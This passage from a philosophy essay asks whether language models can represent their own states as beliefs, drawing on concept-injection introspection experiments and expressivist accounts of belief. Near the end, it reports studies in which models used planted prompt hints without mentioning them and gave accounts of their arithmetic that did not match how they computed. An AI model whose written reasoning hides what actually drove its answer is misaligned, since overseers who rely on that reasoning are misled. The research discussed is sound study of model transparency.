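Tiehen takes the claim about associations from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with old church records from Murcia, Spain, where rain was 71 per cent more likely on days within a month of the church's prayers for it. Economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and that long droughts tended to end in rain. The association alone cannot rule out that the prayers caused the rain.

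A model trained only on those records could not tell either. But models also train on the economists' explanation and on reports of many experiments in which somebody changed one thing and saw what followed. Tiehen could reply that a model may repeat the word "causes" without understanding it. That reply is weaker for models trained by trial and error. A model that changes a line of code and then learns whether the program works has information about the effects of its own actions, not just an association in someone else's records.

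Tiehen also proposes that models pass tests about beliefs by a different mechanism than people do. That may be true, but a different mechanism could still give a model the concept of belief. The argument relies on the view that people understand minds through a causal theory. Tiehen sets aside the rival view that people use their own minds to simulate others'.

### Access and guesswork

A model has privileged access to one of its states if it can find out about the state in a way that an outside observer cannot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, which suggests it used information the records did not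 contain.

A language model may not need to represent any of its own states to predict its answers better than a second model can. Asked which city it would name as the capital of Australia, it could work out an answer internally and then predict that it would give that answer. The second model works things out differently, so its predictions about the first would sometimes be wrong. The first model's procedure is much like Shah and Velleman's method for finding out what one already believes, except that a person using their method thinks of her answer as a sign of a belief, while the model only has to turn its answer into a prediction.

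*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that accurate behaviour often doesn't establish introspection without evidence about the mechanism. It also reports Li and colleagues' finding that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. This too might be because a model can use its own workings without describing them.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no sign that models consult their own states when judging grammar. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model consults its own states, its answers should match its own probabilities better than another model's, but the models' answers did not. Binder and colleagues had trained their model to predict itself, which may explain part of the difference in results.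 Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also point out that the models in the negative study were smaller.

A model can appear to introspect when it is only guessing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote a sentence and then estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Across the range of temperatures tested, they generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model shown the same request and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

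Training a model to introspect does not necessarily solve this problem. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model can describe its internal state without relying on that state, much as someone might pass an eye test by memorising the chart. Altering the internal state during training, like changing the chart, reduced the problem.

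### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a Claude model could detect a thought injected into it, a method that does not depend on comparing the model with an observer. He recorded the model's internal numbers while it processed a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average of the numbers recorded for other words. He used the difference as the model's representation of dust. He then added this difference to the model's internal numbers while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

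With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before it mentioned the concept. In 100 trials without a planted concept, none of the Claude models Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect one. The 20 per cent figure does not cover the newer models Anthropic has released since.

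Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state by reading its own output. The report must also come from the model's internal representation of itself as being in that state. For example, a model in which the concept of love has been planted might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" just because the concept led directly to the word, without representing itself as thinking about anything.

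Lindsey asked the model a yes-or-no question, whether it detected a thought, because a representation of dust makes the word "dust" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it should make "yes" more likely. Planting concepts did not lead the model to answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey admits that this is only indirect evidence for the last condition. The model failed on most trials. In one, after he planted the concept "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

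In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", at the start of the model's answer. The model disowned the word as an accident, but when he also planted the concept of bread at an earlier point, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have compared what it had written with a record of its earlier state, and nobody had asked it to introspect when the word appeared.

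Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at various layers. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent, but neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection. Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false alarm rate could be almost 10 per cent, which is still far below 53.9 per cent.

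Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8 per cent) were "apple". If the model could tell what the planted concept was about, its mistakes should have been related to that concept, as "bread" is to "butter". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They attribute the correct answers to the planting itself, which makes the models more likely to talk about the planted concept.

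They also found that planted concepts made the models say yes to some strange questions. At settings where Qwen often reported injections, it claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At other layers, however, it reported injections in itself clearly more often than it made any of these errors, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain all of its reports about itself.

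### An alarm or a thought about a thought

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the detection works in Google's Gemma3-27B. Some components respond soon after a disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This looks more like a smoke alarm than a thought about a thought. However, the study finds that the detection is not just the result of some concepts happening to push the model towards "yes".

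The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from training after pretraining. The pretrained Gemma model claimed to detect an injected thought 42.3 per cent of the time when there was none, and about as often when there was one. In OLMo, a model whose training stages researchers can examine separately, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned Gemma model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts.

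*Latent Introspection* (2026) found something similar after injecting a concept while a model processed earlier text, then removing it before asking the model about it. The probability that the model would answer "yes" rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but its middle layers contained a clearer sign of the injection, which a test that relied on printed answers would have missed.

A model might detect a disturbance without representing any internal state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) discusses the objection that models detect an anomaly without recognising that it is internal, since they cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Lindsey's models did better on a related test, where they could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had planted as they processed it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*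 (2026) keeps the text the same and varies where in it the disturbance occurs, to test whether a model can report the position. A model that can do this is responding to something that is not in the text, though it might still represent the disturbance only as something odd about that part of the text.

Even if we take the successes at face value, none of these experiments plants a belief. The concept of dust is neither true nor false, so a model that detects it has not detected that it regards anything as true. A more relevant test would compare two attitudes to the same proposition. Researchers could get a model to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia for the sake of argument, and train it further to treat Sydney as the capital in earnest. If they found the internal difference between the two conditions, they could switch it and ask the model whether it believed that Sydney was the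 capital or was only assuming it. If the model's answer changed to match while the text stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model can represent one of its own states as a belief.

### What a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, examines the states that a model is ready to talk about. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the model's internal numbers would affect its final layer:

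J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer for that token or a later one. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a list from layer ℓ by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for words shows which words that list would tend to make the model print, now or later. Because of the averaging, these are words the model is generally ready to print, whether or not it prints them this time.

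Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model read a passage in Spanish. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

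So one state controls what the model says about the passage, and a different state controls how it continues the passage. The first is the better candidate for a belief, because the model uses it to answer several different questions. But a model could therefore report that belief accurately and still be wrong about much of what it does. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. People make similar mistakes. In studies of choice blindness, they may fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for another.

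Some of the words that Gurnee and colleagues found seem to be about the model itself. After fine-tuning, "fictional" appeared while the model was playing another character, and "damn" appeared when it had failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Dehaene and Naccache call such observations preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and note that the pretrained model did not seem to show them. The most interesting word is "damn", which suggests that the model registered one of its own states as a failure. But the failure was in following an instruction about what to think, which had nothing to do with truth. Words such as "fake", which do concern truth, appeared when the model read made-up search results, but there the model was assessing the results and not anything it believed.

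### Rechecking a sum

Reasoning models print their working before they answer. Suppose one adds a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. It prints "Let me check that", adds the column again and gets 1,243. It then finds a mistake in the first attempt and changes its answer. The model seems to closely fit Shah and Velleman's example of someone who will not believe that the sum is 1,234 until she has checked it.

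But the model may only be computing. A spreadsheet can add a column in two ways and show a warning if the totals differ, just by comparing two numbers. Training can lead models to do something similar. If a program rewards correct totals, training will strengthen the tendency to check whenever checking makes a correct total more likely. The toddler who looks behind the sofa also replaces one answer with another, without thinking about her beliefs.

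The person in Shah and Velleman's example would act on her total if she had to, even while treating it as a hypothesis. We therefore cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it treats a total as a hypothesis, treats it as a belief, or does not classify it at all.

Seeing whether a model checks its work more when more is at stake also would not show whether it thinks about its own beliefs. Shah and Velleman think people have practical reasons to believe immediately that there is a predator in the shadows, but only to suspect that they have proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. A model could respond to such reasons by calculating whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose one addition in ten is wrong, a wrong total costs $50, and a check costs $2 and always finds the mistake. Checking is worthwhile because it saves an average of 0.1 × $50 = $5. This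 calculation involves additions and costs, but not the concept of belief.

Shah and Velleman allow that someone can deliberate without the word "belief", but only if she thinks of a state that she is going to be in. A model doesn't meet this condition just by printing "My answer could be wrong", because an answer is something the model prints, and a quiz contestant's answer can be wrong even if she was only guessing. The model would have to represent something closer to "I am about to treat 1,234 as settled, and I should do that only if it is the sum".

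Researchers could at least test whether a model is really checking its answer. Shah and Velleman note that people can pretend to recheck something obvious with no chance of changing their minds. A model might likewise print "Let me check that" and then repeat the total it had already printed. If researchers changed the total in its working before it began to check, a model that was really checking would usually restore the right one. Such corrections would show that its answer was regulated for truth, but not that the model had thought about its own state.

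The working a model writes out is also an unreliable guide to what produced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of cases. In another experiment, the first option was the right answer to every example in the prompt, and models went on to favour the first option. In a long addition, the working probably does help to produce the answer, because the model reads its earlier totals as it continues. But those totals could help even if a remark such as "I'm not sure yet" described nothing inside the model.

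The closest thing to evidence that a standard can guide a model comes from a training method that Gurnee and colleagues devised. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among the words it was ready to use. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, most of the improvement disappeared. So a standard that the model could state had come to affect its behaviour even when it was not stating it, which resembles the looser kind of guidance that comes from having internalised a norm.

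These principles were about how to behave, but researchers could try the same method with truth. They could train a model to say, when interrupted, whether it had good enough evidence for what it currently accepted. If the model then made fewer mistakes when it wasn't interrupted, and the mistakes returned once researchers removed its representation of itself as accepting something without good enough evidence, a conceptualist would have good reason to say that the truth norm was guiding it. If removing a representation of the evidence also brought the mistakes back, the model might only have learned to consider evidence more carefully.

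### Unwitting believers that can talk about belief

Some language models can sometimes report a disturbance in their own processing, so the claim that language models in general lack self-representation is too strong. But none of these experiments shows that a model can represent one of its states as a belief, which is the ability that matters for the truth norm. For now, conceptualists should treat models roughly as they treat toddlers. If some of a model's states are acceptances that respond to evidence, the model can be an unwitting believer. Its beliefs can be false, and we can call them incorrect, but the truth norm does not guide it in forming them.

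Unlike a toddler, a model may be able to explain what a false belief is, predict what someone with a false belief will do, and discuss Davidson, without applying the concept of belief to itself. If this is enough for having the concept, then being guided by the truth norm requires more than having it. The believer must also be able to apply it to her own states while making up her mind. This requirement hardly needs stating for people, because those who understand other people's beliefs can usually think about their own, but models may show that the first ability can exist without the second.

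Asking a model whether it thinks about its own beliefs would not settle the matter. Shah and Velleman think we should usually, but not always, defer to people about what they believe. If a man says he believes his cough is nothing serious, yet constantly takes his temperature and reads about lung cancer, we may doubt that he believes it. We have even less reason to defer to a model that says it has beliefs, or that it has none, if its developers trained it to say so.

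On Shah and Velleman's expressivist account, even complete knowledge of a model would not quite settle whether it has beliefs. Suppose a hospital uses a model for information about drugs, and a games company uses the same model to write dialogue. One of the model's internal states represents the safe dose of a drug as 50 milligrams, when the safe dose is 5, and this state responds to evidence to some extent. The hospital holds the state to the standard of truth and calls it a false belief, while the games company doesn't care whether it is true and calls it material for stories. On the expressivist account, they could agree on every fact about the state and still disagree about whether to call it a belief.

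This makes what a model believes depend partly on who its customers are, which may seem to be a defect. But on Shah and Velleman's view, nobody may hold a state to the standard of truth unless the model has some disposition to meet that standard, so the hospital could not turn a random number into a belief by taking it seriously. They also say that people find it hard not to apply the standard to a thought that plays an important part in guiding their own behaviour. Something similar seems true of the hospital, which could hardly let the model's state guide its prescriptions without caring whether it was true.

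The decision can also change the model. If the hospital complains, the developers may train the model until the state responds better to evidence about drugs. A father who corrects his toddler has a similar effect on the child, but developers can change far more of a model's states, and much faster. Treating the states as beliefs can therefore bring them closer to meeting the descriptive part of the concept of belief.

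The expressivist view explains well why people who agree about how models work still disagree about whether models have beliefs. It is less satisfying in the case of the dose. An expressivist can call the model's state incorrect whether or not anyone else cares about it, as with the toddler's belief, but he cannot say that the games company overlooks a fact when it declines to call the state incorrect. Anyone who thinks the company does overlook a fact needs an account on which the standard comes from somewhere else, such as what developers trained the state to do.
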